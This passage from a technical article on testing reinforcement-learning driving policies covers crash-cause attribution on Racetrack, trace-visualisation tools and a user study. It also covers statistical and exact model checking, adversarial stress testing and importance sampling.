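|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed brake | braking | 2 | −1 | cancels it | bad luck |
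| Missing brake | faulty | 2 | 0 | has no effect | bad decision |
| Doomed start | braking | 3 | −1 | does not strike | a start that no policy could save |

After one step, all three cars are in cell 2 at speed 2, and they hit the wall on the next move. Their positions are the same throughout, and they crash in the same place. The place of the crash is all that P(p, v, q) adds to the start configuration.

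### Luck and decisions in one run

Many crashes have more than one cause. On a small map, exact model checking gives the lowest achievable crash probability P*(s) for every state s, and a tester can use it to measure how much each step contributed. Let R(s, a) be the lowest achievable crash probability once the policy has chosen acceleration a in state s, but before the noise is known. If the car reaches state s⁺ when the acceleration works and s⁻ when it fails, then

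R(s, a) = 0.8 · P*(s⁺) + 0.2 · P*(s⁻).

Choosing a raises the risk from P*(s) to R(s, a), or leaves it unchanged if a is the best choice. The noise then moves the risk from R(s, a) to either P*(s⁺) or P*(s⁻). This change can be positive or negative, and on average it is zero. When the car crashes, the risk is 1, so for every crashed run

1 = P*(start) + D + L,

where D is the sum of the increases due to decisions and L is the sum of the changes due to noise.

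| Run | P*(start) | D | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed brake | 0.232 | 0 | 0.768 |
| Missing brake | 0.232 | 0.768 | 0 |
| Doomed start | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In another run, the car starts at rest in cell 0 and tries to accelerate towards the wall. The acceleration works, but two braking attempts fail and the car crashes. P* is 0 at the start because the car could have stayed there. The pointless decision to accelerate raises the risk to 0.8 · 0.04 = 0.032, and the noise accounts for the other 0.968.

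If every run ends, the noise terms average to zero over all runs from the same start, including the successful ones. The average of D is then P − P*, the avoidable part of the crash probability, so the traces show which decisions make up that part.

A car on a real track has to leave its start cell at some point, but a calculation with P* would count leaving as a small mistake. A tester who wants the car to finish the race should replace P* with 1 − G*, the lowest achievable probability of not reaching the goal.

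Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, use a stricter definition that ignores probabilities. A state is safe if some policy starting there never leads to a failure, whatever the outcomes of its actions. A fault is a safe state paired with an action that leads from it to an unsafe one.

In the corridor, a moving car can always crash if its brakes keep failing, so only a car at rest is safe. Nearly every moving car on a slippery Racetrack map can also crash, because if all its accelerations fail, it keeps going straight until it hits a wall or crosses the goal line. Under this definition, the first acceleration would be the fault in almost every crash from rest. The definition suits systems in which failure must be impossible, but the split into D and L is more useful on Racetrack.

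### Finding a bad decision without P*

On larger maps, where P* is not available, a tester can change one decision in a failed run and see whether the failure disappears. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement* (2024) describes one such method, which looks for the earliest bad decision by comparing a failed trace with one in which the controller acted differently. In a simulated moon landing, some controllers fired the main engine and missed the landing pad, while a run with a different action succeeded. In an F-16 simulation, the aircraft failed to reach its target altitude in time because the controller had lowered the nose.

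This comparison is easy on Racetrack because the model draws the noise independently of the chosen acceleration. A tester can repeat a crashed run with one acceleration changed and the same recorded noise. In the failed-brake run, that noise would have made any other first acceleration fail too, so the car would still have crashed.

The car that started at rest would not have crashed if it had stayed still. By this test, accelerating caused the crash, although it had raised the risk by only 0.032. Repeating a run with the same noise shows, in hindsight, what would have prevented that particular crash. To reduce future crashes, an engineer needs to know which decisions raise the risk, and that requires many runs with fresh noise.

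A failure is a fault of the policy only if another policy could have done better. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fišer et al., 2022) bases its tests on this idea and uses optimistic and pessimistic bounds to decide cases where the best achievable result is unknown. On Racetrack, a simple hand-written controller could provide a pessimistic bound. If it gets through a bend far more often than the network does from the same start, most of the network's crashes there are avoidable, even if the controller is far from perfect. If the controller crashes too, it remains unknown whether the network's crashes were avoidable.

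Their experiments used classical planning, in which every action has a single known outcome. In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues extended policy testing to actions with several possible outcomes. A central step in their method is deciding whether a state is safe. Schmalz and Jain show that the most effective algorithm for this step can take time exponential in the number of states, and offer one that runs in polynomial time even in the worst case.

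P* cannot be computed for real robots, so people have to judge the runs. *DreamAvoid* (2026), a study of robot arms that plug in chargers and insert screws, reports an audit of 44 failed trials based on video and motion logs. The auditors excluded two trials in which the safety mechanism had not started in time. They attributed each of the other 42 failures to the last evaluated action that led directly to the first irreversible change, such as the gripper slipping off a cap.

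A fixed rule like this makes the audit repeatable, but the action it selects may not be the real mistake. In 36 of the 42 trials, the robot's scoring model had rated the action hazardous, and the robot took it because every other candidate scored even lower. The robot may have had no good option left by then, like the car in cell 2 at speed 2.

### Three views of the same runs

TraceVis shows the traces of one start configuration at a time. The largest trace file contains 18,270 runs, which take 44 steps on average and 65 at most. Drawing them all on the track at once would make individual runs hard to follow, so the tool offers three views.

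The stacked view stacks complete traces above the track, sorted by end cell. Runs that reach the goal are blue to cyan, and runs that crash are orange to red. The user can select a group, such as the runs that end at a particular wall cell, and narrow the selection to a single run. Tominski, Schumann and colleagues had already used such stacks above an ordinary map in *Stacking Based Visualization of Trajectory Attribute Data*, for example to show radiation levels along the highway between Tokyo and Fukushima.

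Many runs from the same start are identical. For one start configuration with 17,530 traces, removing the duplicates left 2,856. This makes the stack easier to read, but the user can no longer tell from it how common each run is.

The loss is uneven. Suppose every run from a start takes 14 steps, each with an acceleration that fails with probability 0.2, and every pattern of successes and failures gives a different trace. Among 17,530 runs there would be about 3,200 different traces, close to the number in the TraceVis example. Runs with six or more failures would make up about 4% of all runs but 22% of the different traces, because many runs share each pattern with few failures and collapse into a single trace. A user who judged by the height of the stack would think runs with six or more failures were about five times as common as they are.

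Removing duplicates also helps much less when runs are long. If all 44 accelerations in a run could fail, 18,270 runs would contain only about seven identical pairs.

The segment view combines the runs by the moves they share. A segment is a single move between two states. The tool draws each segment once, as an arc whose height and brightness show how often it occurs, so the most common route stands out. Because the view aggregates runs, it can hide which segments belong to the same run.

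Suppose 1,000 cars pass through one cell on a straight, 500 at speed 2 and 500 at speed 3. A steady policy keeps every car at its current speed, so 500 leave at each speed. A levelling policy brakes the fast cars and accelerates the slow ones, and a fifth of these attempts fail. On average, 400 fast cars that braked and 100 slow cars that failed to accelerate leave at speed 2, and the other 500 leave at speed 3. The two policies make different decisions for every car, but the arcs into and out of the cell are the same for both. Following a few individual runs would reveal the difference.

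The third view, called spacetime, draws each segment at a height that depends on when it occurs. This makes it possible to see whether a car stops or visits the same place twice, and to tell fast runs from slow ones, but it also adds clutter. For example, if a car at rest fails to accelerate on its first move and then drives the usual route, all its later segments appear one step higher than those of the other cars.

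The small spheres between the segments are red where noise struck and green where it did not. When a view combines several runs, each sphere's colour lies between red and green, depending on how often noise struck at that point. With many runs, this frequency approaches the model's noise level, so the colour is of little use for finding the cause of the crashes.

Counting crashed and successful runs separately is more informative than pooling them. Suppose a car's brake fails at a certain point in 20% of runs, and the car later crashes with probability 0.5 if the brake fails and 0.05 if it works. The brake then fails in 71% of the runs that crash (0.10 of 0.14) but only 12% of the others. From a difference this large, the tester could conclude that the outcome depends heavily on whether the brake works at that point.

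### A turn that relied on luck

One trace that Klauck describes starts in a narrow space with walls to the left and right, with the car moving left and away from the goal. The safest response would be to turn on the spot by reducing the sideways speed to zero and only then accelerating towards the goal.

The policy accelerated hard to the right instead. This put the car on a curve that would just miss the right-hand wall if every acceleration worked. Some of them failed, and the car crashed.

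The chosen accelerations show that the policy had taken a line with no margin for a failed move, on a road where one acceleration in five fails. If getting through a curve depends on two particular accelerations both working, for instance, the policy fails in 36% of attempts. A tester who looked only at the noise record would miss this and blame the crash on bad luck.

Neither the crash probability from this start nor the location of the crash would have revealed the plan behind it. The researchers say they would have missed the behaviour without a detailed view of the traces, and that seems right here. But the trace shows only that the policy made this mistake once. Further simulation would be needed to estimate the risk of the slower turn and the number of other starts from which the policy drives the same way.

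Traces can also be used to check the estimates, since the share of crashed runs in a trace file should match the crash probability reported for that start. In the TraceVis data the two at first disagreed, which led the researchers to find an error in how the traces passed from modes to the display.

### Traces in traffic

The traffic tool that Gros and colleagues published in 2025 works from recorded runs and needs no separate estimate for each start configuration.

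The driving task is more complex than Racetrack. A navigation program sets the route, and the network must follow it without an accident. Ice can make the car slide in a random direction, sand can stop it, and broken road can damage its tyres and limit its speed to 1 for the rest of the run. Other cars keep to the right, drive at a constant speed of 1, and turn randomly at junctions.

For each state in the recorded runs, the tool calculates the time to collision D, which is the number of steps until the car would hit another car if both kept their current velocity. States with D from 0 to 3 count as critical. A D of 0 means a crash, including a crash into a wall.

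The tool groups the critical states by the car's position and by D. At each position it draws a circle with four rings, one for each value of D, with 0 at the centre. The colour of a ring shows the number of states in the group. Clicking on the circle lists these states, and a red cross marks where the collision could happen.

A separate chart shows other properties of each state, such as the car's speed, its distance to the wall, the number of other cars in view and whether a crash followed. The user can filter by any of these, for example to select all states one step from a collision and compare those in which the car avoided it with those in which it crashed. TraceVis sorts runs by where they end, but with these filters the user can also find near misses in runs that later reached the goal.

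From any state, the user can open the full trace. It shows the paths of all cars and a timeline, with critical states in red and irregular ones, such as those with noise or damaged tyres, in yellow. Arrows show the velocity and acceleration at the selected step. If noise affected the move, the trace shows both the intended cell and the one the car reached. The tool can also number the cells that the car crossed during the move, which helps when ice or sand changed the car's course partway.

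The rings show counts, not rates, so they partly reflect how many runs pass through a place. Suppose 1,000 runs pass through one junction and 20 become critical there, while 30 runs pass through another and 15 become critical. The first junction would show the higher count, even though only 2% of its runs become critical, compared with half at the second. Dividing each count by the number of passing runs would correct this.

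The time to collision also misses some dangers. A car that is about to turn into the network's path does not count until that car's current velocity points that way. A wall counts only after a car has hit it, so the outer rings show no warning when a car is speeding towards a wall.

### The user study

Gros and colleagues tested the traffic tool with 68 students. They recruited the students in the computer science building and in lectures, and paid them 20 euros each. Half used the full tool. The other half used a simpler program that showed the traces and marked the states where noise had occurred, but did not provide an overview, highlight critical states, or display velocities, actions or the cells crossed during a move. Both groups first had unlimited time to practise.

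In the first part, participants had 20 minutes to sort seven given situations into seven classes. Each class specified whether the situation was critical and what happened next. An accident could be avoidable, unavoidable or due to noise, and a critical situation without an accident could be due to the agent's driving or to luck.

The group with the full tool did better on all but one question, but none of the differences was statistically significant at the 95% level. The paper gives p-values for six questions, ranging from 0.08 to 1.00. With 34 people in each group, a test on a single question would reliably detect only a difference of about a third or more in the share of correct answers, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

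The classes are also hard to tell apart. In the text, the paper classifies one of its example crashes as an accident caused by noise, but the picture's caption lists it as an unavoidable accident. This may be a mistake, but both labels can be correct if noise puts the car in a state where a crash is unavoidable.

In the second part, participants had 30 minutes to find one situation of each class and explain why it belonged to that class. Two experts marked the answers. The group with the full tool gave about 15% more correct answers. Its members also explained 90.14% of their correct answers correctly, which the researchers describe as a 22% improvement over the other group. These results were significant at the 99% level. The effect was medium for the number of correct answers and large for the number of correctly explained answers. Leaving out participants who gave odd answers did not change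 the findings.

The second part is good evidence that the full tool helps people find and explain situations in a set of recorded runs. Part of the advantage is unsurprising, because five of the seven classes require a critical situation and only the full tool marked critical situations in red. The study does not show which of the tool's features caused the advantage.

Both groups could see traces, so the study does not compare traces with aggregate figures such as crash probabilities or heat maps. Participants also did not have to judge how common a fault was. It is still unknown whether people who read traces find more faults than people who read only heat maps.

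### What a reader of traces can miss

A single trace does not show how often the policy fails. A trace containing an unsafe turn would look the same whether that turn happens in nearly every run from the same initial state or in one out of a thousand.

A reader can estimate how common a behavior is in a group of traces by inspecting a sample, but only if the sample is random. If 12 of 20 randomly chosen crashes involve cutting a corner, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the true share of such crashes is 36% to 81%. The same count gives no usable estimate if the reader picked the 20 most striking crashes.

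Careful audits have the same problem with small samples. In the *DreamAvoid* audit, the scoring model had detected the danger in 36 of 42 cases, or 85.7%, with a 95% interval from 72.2% to 93.3%. The auditors looked only at failed trials, so this figure does not show how often the model raises false alarms.

Reading only crashes is misleading because a feature of most crashes can look like the cause even when it is just as common in successful runs. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 runs crash, and the car entered a bend at full speed in 90 of those crashes and in 810 of the 900 successful runs. The crash rate is then 10% for fast and slow cars alike, so the speed made no difference.

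Some failures have no single cause. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) analyses 2,518 runs of language-model agents, programs that carry out long tasks step by step. In 588 runs (23%), the agent failed without a single decisive mistake. In another 343 (14%), it succeeded despite a mistake flagged in the analysis. These agents are very different from a network that steers a car on a grid, but small errors can add up over a Racetrack run too. A policy that enters every bend slightly too fast may crash in the fifth after a single failed brake, and a reader of that trace would probably look only at the fifth bend.

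Rare failures may not appear in the traces. By the approximation P ≈ 3/n from the second section, a failure with probability 0.0001 needs about 30,000 runs to appear at least once with 95% probability. It takes about 157,000 runs to collect ten such failures to compare with the same probability.

The largest trace file in the TraceVis data, with 18,270 runs, would have a 16% chance of containing no example of a failure with probability 0.0001 per run. Most starts have fewer runs, so the chance of missing such a failure is higher. A start from which no run crashes probably gets only about 490 runs, which would have a 5% chance of including one. The files are therefore smallest for the starts that look safe, where a rare fault is hardest to find.

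Other studies use far fewer runs. *ROVER* (2025) checked safety rules on 100 recorded runs of a policy that drives in the video game Mario Kart, all in the same static environment. A failure with probability 0.01 per run would have more than a one-in-three chance of not appearing in any of them.

Finally, a trace records the actions the policy took but not how it valued the alternatives. The Q-value display of Groß and colleagues partly fills this gap by simulating a run from any start the user clicks on and drawing all nine Q-values above each state. The user can see whether the fatal acceleration had a much higher Q-value than the others or one only slightly higher than that of a safer acceleration. But each click produces only one run, and another run from the same start may end differently.

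### From the overview to a single run and back

Maps and probabilities show how often and where a policy fails, while traces suggest why. Both tools for Racetrack lead the user from an overview down to single runs. A tester who wants to act on what the runs suggest needs one more step, a new estimate:

1. Look at the crash probabilities of all start positions, for several start velocities, and find the places where they are high.
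2. Choose one start configuration there and check, if P* or a good bound on it is available, that the risk is avoidable.
3. Select the runs from this start that end at the same stretch of wall.
4. Read a random sample of them, along with some successful runs from the same start, and write down the suspected fault as a rule that a program can check, such as "the network accelerates in state s".
5. Run new simulations to measure how often the suspected fault occurs and how many crashes it causes.

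For the last step, the tester can let the simulator overrule the network in state s and leave all its other decisions unchanged. Suppose that 30% of runs from the chosen start crash and that 40% of runs pass through s, none of them twice. From s, the car crashes with probability 0.6 if the network accelerates as usual and with probability 0.1 if the simulator makes it brake. Correcting this one decision would then lower the crash probability by

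0.4 · (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.2,

from 0.3 to 0.1. The suspected fault accounts for two thirds of the crashes from this start, which no number of individual traces could have established by inspection.

As when retesting suspicious starts, the new runs have to be separate from those the tester has already read. It also makes sense to measure the same decision from neighbouring starts, because a fault that matters from one start may rarely occur from the others.

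Gros and colleagues list adding statistical model checking results to their traffic tool as future work, along with methods that test whether a failure was avoidable. Until then, users can find and explain a dangerous situation with the tool, but have to measure its probability by other means. If braking in s hardly changes the estimated crash probability, the explanation was wrong, however plausible the trace looked, and the tester has to go back to the runs.

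## When the start states are too many to list

The maps and tables of crash probabilities in the previous sections came from testing a list of start configurations one by one. This is feasible on a track as small as Barto-small, but most control problems have far too many start states to list.

### Why the Racetrack maps do not carry over

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of cars, as the second section showed. A tester could still draw a map for the network's own car, but each cell would show either an average over the positions of the other cars or the result for one arrangement of them.

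A Racetrack state contains a position, so it has an obvious place on a map, but a camera image does not. Two images of almost the same situation can differ in thousands of pixels, while a pedestrian can appear in only a few. Arranging start states by pixel values would therefore not put states with similar dangers next to each other.

A network may also observe only part of the state. In the MiniGrid collection, for example, the agent observes a limited section of the grid. Two start states can produce the same observation but have different crash probabilities if an obstacle outside the agent's view is approaching in only one of them. A map arranged by observation would average their crash probabilities.

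Even the original heat map relies on grouping the start configurations by position and testing only one from each group. The DSMC researchers think this approach makes sense for many other systems, but they say that how to divide the states, or help users divide them, is an open question. They expect physical location to work in many cases. On Barto-small, grouping by location missed the two dangerous velocities before the last bend, so location alone can be too coarse even on a small track.

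### Testing without a formal model

The modes checker needs a formal model of the task, written in a modelling language. Most benchmarks in AI research are ordinary simulation programs without such a model, but many share an interface called Gymnasium, through which a training program starts a run, chooses actions and receives observations. PyDSMC, a Python tool that Gros and colleagues published in 2025, performs statistical model checking through this interface.

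PyDSMC measures properties of whole runs, such as the return, the number of steps or the probability of reaching the goal. Users can add any property they can calculate from the record of a run. They can set a limit on the error, the number of runs or the computing time. By default, the tool continues until the error is at most 5% of the estimate, at 95% confidence.

This default works poorly when crashes are rare. With the textbook interval, the tool needs about 17,700 runs for a crash probability of 0.08 and about 1.5 million for 0.001. But if no run in the first batch crashes, the interval has a width of 0 and the tool stops immediately. Using a fixed error, which the tool also offers, avoids the huge run counts, and using a sound method avoids the false certainty of a zero-width interval.

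As the second section described, these researchers found that training curves misstate a network's performance. They checked three common ways of presenting such curves: a single training run, the mean of ten runs with a confidence interval, and the mean of ten runs with the lowest and highest values. None reliably predicted the results of separate test runs. The researchers searched for and found a few cases in which the training curve was good enough, but developers cannot tell without test runs whether theirs is one of those cases.

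Sound methods for estimating the return also require the user to enter correct limits for it. For the benchmark ProcGrid Traffic Gym, an extension of Racetrack, the paper gives return limits of −100 and 150, but the rewards for subgoals and the goal line can add up to 250, and the measured average was about 209. If the researchers entered the printed limits, the interval for this return had no guarantee.

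### Where the start states come from

In PyDSMC, the simulator's reset function sets the start state before each run. According to the documentation of Gymnasium's *Env* class, this function often picks the start state partly at random so that the agent learns to cope with many situations. In the PyDSMC experiments, the MiniGrid agent started in a random cell and the simulated robots in random poses.

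The result is then a pooled estimate. If the reset function picks start state s with probability w(s), the tool estimates

Σ w(s) · P(s),

where P(s) is the failure probability from s. The weights come from whoever wrote the reset function, usually with training in mind, and they may have little to do with how often each start occurs in use.

In ProcGrid Traffic Gym, even the track is random. The researchers report a probability of 0.08 for hitting a wall, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.09. The network might have had an 8% risk on every track, or it might have crashed every time on 8% of the tracks and never on the rest.

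To get separate values, the user has to fix the start state or record it. The usage examples that Gros and colleagues provide for version 0.3.9 show no setting for the start state, but they do show two ways to pass one to the simulator. The function that creates the test environments forwards unknown arguments to the simulator, which is enough if the simulator accepts a start state as an argument. The function also accepts wrappers, small pieces of code that sit between the tool and the simulator. A wrapper can replace the reset call:

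```python
class FixedStart(gym.Wrapper):
    def reset(self, *, seed=None, options=None):
        start = {"position": (3, 4), "velocity": (1, 0)}
        return self.env.reset(seed=seed, options=start)
```

If the user adds `wrappers=[FixedStart]` when creating the environments, every run begins at (3, 4) with velocity (1, 0). This works only if the simulator reads these two options, because each Gymnasium simulator defines which options it supports. For other simulators, the user has to change the reset function.

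Setting the random seed does not hold the start state fixed while letting the noise vary. PyDSMC's `env_seed` makes the sequence of random starts repeatable, but the starts still differ from run to run. A wrapper that passed the same seed at every reset would fix both the start state and the noise. If the policy also always picked the same action in the same state, all runs would be identical, and the estimated crash probability would be exactly 0 or 1.

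When there are many start states, it is easier to record where each run started. A user-defined property takes the record of the whole run and returns a number. If the regions are numbered, it can return 2r for a run that started in region r and did not crash, and 2r + 1 if the run crashed. The tool can store this number for every run, and the user can calculate a crash rate for each region. The average of these numbers is meaningless, so the user should set a fixed number of runs instead of waiting for the average to settle. If the agent's observations do not show where it started, a wrapper has to add this information to the record.

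Recording each run's start state gives imprecise crash rates for regions where few runs start. If 1% of starts fall in a region, 18,445 runs include only about 184 from there, and the error in that region's crash rate can be as large as 0.07. Fixing the start state lets the tester make as many runs as needed in such a region.

### How to tell whether a region is too coarse

A regional crash rate is useful if the starts in the region have similar crash probabilities, but we cannot tell from this rate, or from any other pooled estimate, whether those probabilities are similar.

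The tester can find out by making two runs from each random start, with fresh noise each time. The probability that both runs crash is the average of P(s)², so

variance of P(s) = Prob(both runs crash) − (average crash probability)².

In the earlier example, 54 of 5,473 starts were bad, and the average crash probability was 0.00987. If we picked 10,000 starts at random and ran the policy twice from each, both runs would crash for about 99 of them. If every start had a crash probability of 0.00987, both runs would crash for only about one. This test takes 20,000 runs, about as many as a single estimate with the Okamoto bound, and doesn't need a list of starts. It shows that the region needs to be divided, but it doesn't show where to divide it.

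### Dividing the starts by chosen features

The most direct way to divide the start states is to choose a few features in advance, such as speed, distance to the next car and lighting, then split each feature into ranges and test every combination. The results are easy to read, and each combination gets its own failure probability. But the number of combinations grows quickly, and eight features with five ranges each give 390,625.

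Testing only the hardest combinations assumes that a controller that passes a hard test will pass easier ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) examines this assumption in simulated driving and concludes that it generally does not hold for autonomous driving systems. For each start state of the tested car, the researchers varied two other quantities that describe the situation. To measure difficulty, they calculated the limits beyond which no policy could drive on safely. They classify failures in easier tests as irrational, including both unsafe driving and needless caution. A tester therefore cannot assume that the starts between two successful tests are safe.

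A tester who chooses features in advance can also miss the one that matters. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) compared divisions fixed before the test with methods that use earlier results to decide where to look next. The adaptive methods were substantially better at detecting groups with high failure rates, and their statistical guarantees remain valid even though the tester checks the results repeatedly. The experiment used partly artificial data and did not involve control policies, but the same approach could work for start states. An adaptive method can still find only groups that its features can describe.

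### Grouping recorded runs afterwards

A tester can record many random runs and look for what the failed ones have in common, without choosing regions first. A decision tree, for example, repeatedly splits the start states at the feature value that best separates crashes from successes. The splits might show that most crashes began at a speed above 2 with another car less than four cells ahead.

The 2025 traffic tool uses a simpler grouping, by position and time to collision, but its user study did not test whether the grouping itself reveals more faults.

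A group's failure rate tends to come out too high when it is estimated from the same runs that suggested the group, just as the largest of several estimates tends to be too high. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a method for diagnosing failures of AI agents, includes a suitable check. It describes each failure mode by an error that occurs in several failed runs but not in a set of contrasting failures. It then creates new tasks that keep the suspected trigger and change the rest, to see whether the error recurs. For a driving policy, this would mean keeping the speed and the gap to the car ahead while changing the track.

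Like reading traces, grouping cannot find a fault that never occurred in the recorded runs.

### Searching for failures

A search spends most of its runs where it expects failures. Adaptive stress testing is a well-known version in which a second learning program, the adversary, chooses the disturbances that affect the controller, such as failed brakes or gusts of wind. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the procedure:

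1. The adversary picks a disturbance.
2. The simulator applies it, lets the controller act and reports whether a failure has occurred.
3. The adversary receives a reward that is higher for failures and for likely disturbances.
4. It repeats this over many runs and learns to produce the most likely failures.

An early application tested a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions and identified the most likely flight paths that led to one.

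When the braking policy starts at speed 2 in the corridor with three free cells, such a search finds the most likely crash, in which the first braking attempt fails and the second succeeds too late. This crash has a probability of 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.16, while the total crash probability is 0.232 because there are other ways to crash. The difference is much larger in long runs. If each of 44 accelerations can fail with probability 0.2, no single sequence of outcomes has a probability above 0.8⁴⁴, or about 0.00005, even if the car always crashes.

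The search also does not exclude doomed starts. If it can choose the start speed in the corridor, it will select speed 3 over speed 2, because the most likely crash from speed 3 has a probability of 0.64. A policy test like that of Steinmetz and colleagues should therefore follow every search that chooses its own starts, to determine whether the failure was avoidable.

Searches that learn from a substitute that is easier to run can reduce the number of tests needed on the target system. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) runs many scenarios on a substitute, such as a simpler simulator or a related policy, and a few on the target system. The method learns to correct errors in the substitute's results, then picks target tests that are likely to fail, realistic and different from each other. In driving, robot arm and walking robot tasks, it found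 at best twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods. The number of failures found does not indicate how often the system fails in use.

A predictor of failures also has to balance missed failures against wasted tests. In one setting of *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025), a low threshold caught 98% of failures, but only about 3% of the flagged cases were real failures. With a higher threshold, about 5% of the flagged cases were real failures, but the predictor caught only 87% of all failures. A tester who ran only the flagged cases would then miss the other 13%.

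### From a search back to a probability

A search changes how often each disturbance occurs, so the share of its runs that crash is not an estimate of the crash probability. If an adversary makes each braking attempt in the corridor fail with probability 0.6 instead of 0.2, the car crashes in 74.4% of runs from speed 2.

Importance sampling, a standard method of rare-event simulation, corrects for this. It weights each crash by the true probability of its disturbances divided by their probability under the adversary.

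| Braking attempts | True probability | Adversary's probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails, works | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.667 |
| fails, fails | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.111 |
| works, fails, fails | 0.032 | 0.144 | 0.222 |

The weighted average is 0.24 · 0.667 + 0.36 · 0.111 + 0.144 · 0.222 = 0.232, the correct crash probability. The same correction works for start states if the tester knows how often each one occurs in use and how often the search chose it. The correction fails if the adversary never produces some kind of crash, because weighting cannot add crashes that were never sampled. The tester cannot correct a search that returns only its most likely failure.

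Importance splitting, which the modes checker offers, estimates the crash probability without changing the disturbances. The tester defines levels of danger, for instance by the distance to the nearest wall and the speed towards it. The program starts with ordinary runs, saves the states in which they reach the first level, and starts new runs from those states to see how many reach the next. The estimate is the product of the shares of runs that reach each level.

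Suppose a crash is four steps from the start, each with probability 0.1, so the crash probability is 0.0001. With 1,000 runs per step, or 4,000 in total, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 19% of the true value, assuming that all states saved at the same step are equally dangerous. Ordinary simulation would need about 278,000 runs for the same precision. The DSMC experiments on Racetrack used ordinary runs, so they do not show how many runs splitting would save for a learned driver.

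Splitting saves effort only if its levels lead towards failure. A neural network may suddenly choose a wrong acceleration on an open stretch of road, where distance and speed give no warning. The program would then copy runs near walls and spend little effort on the runs where this failure could occur. The estimate would still be correct on average, but most tests would report a value that is too low and a few would report one that is far too high. Splitting also estimates the failure probability of only one start state or one pool of starts at a time, so it does not replace the choice of regions.

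### Where a formal model exists

If the tester has a formal model, exact checking can sometimes avoid both sampling and the need to choose regions in advance. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) combines the model checker Storm with a simulator, so that networks can be trained and checked on the same model.

The tool runs the network on the start state to get an action, adds the states that can follow that action, and repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. Storm then calculates the failure probability on the resulting Markov chain, up to a small numerical error. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) uses the same method and compares each policy with the best result any policy can achieve.

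Considering only the states a policy can reach can shrink the model considerably. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) checked a network that had to avoid collisions in a small grid world. The full model had 15,625 states, but the network could reach only 625 of them if it always took its highest-rated action.

Their network was designed to choose actions at random, with a higher probability for actions it rated more highly. When they included every action it might choose, the check covered all 15,625 states and took about 22 minutes instead of 1.5 seconds. The collision probability was 0.84 either way. But in the climbing game Crazy Climber, the probability was 0 when the network always took its highest-rated action and 1 when it chose at random. The rule for turning the network's outputs into actions can therefore matter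 more than any sampling error. PyDSMC users also have to choose this rule, and the example in the tool's documentation uses the deterministic one.

The smaller model covers only states the network can reach from the chosen start. To include more starts, a tester can add an artificial first step that leads to each of them. The value at this step is again pooled, but the calculation also produces a separate value for every start.

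COOL-MC can also group these states by rules. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) labelled the states of a hospital treatment model by medical criteria so that researchers could check clinically meaningful groups of patients. It also removed one input feature at a time from the policy and recalculated the probability of survival. A separate measure ranked the feature whose removal lowered survival the most as the most important in 93.4% of states. This analysis could help choose the features by which to divide start states, although a feature that strongly affects the network's decisions need not be the one that separates safe starts from dangerous ones.

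MoGym, a toolbox from the DSMC group, also requires a formal model but estimates a network's performance by simulation, using the tool modes. Networks train on the model through the Gym interface, the predecessor of Gymnasium. On Racetrack, the return was fairly stable late in training, but the saved networks' probability of reaching the goal ranged from about 20% to nearly the optimum. The best network reached the goal with an estimated probability of 97.30%, compared with an exact optimum of 99.99%, so nearly all of its failures were avoidable.

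Exact checking produces a value for every state, which is again too much to read. PMC-VIS, a web-based tool from TU Dresden, displays these values together with the model. Korn, Méndez and colleagues (2023, *PMC-VIS*) developed it because model checkers calculate a lot of information but offer little help in understanding it. The tool draws states as linked points and also uses parallel coordinates, a chart with one vertical axis for each variable. Each state is a line that crosses every axis at its value for that variable, so a user can select the states with a high crash probability and see which speeds or positions they share. Unlike a heat map, the chart does not require states to have a physical location, but thousands of overlapping lines can hide small groups of states.

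The PMC-VIS project page at TU Dresden lists a paper for October 2026 on connecting the tool with others that explain the results of formal methods. Such displays still require a model small enough to calculate. For a driving task with heavy traffic, a tester could check a reduced model with one other car, then start full-traffic simulations from the dangerous states found in that model.
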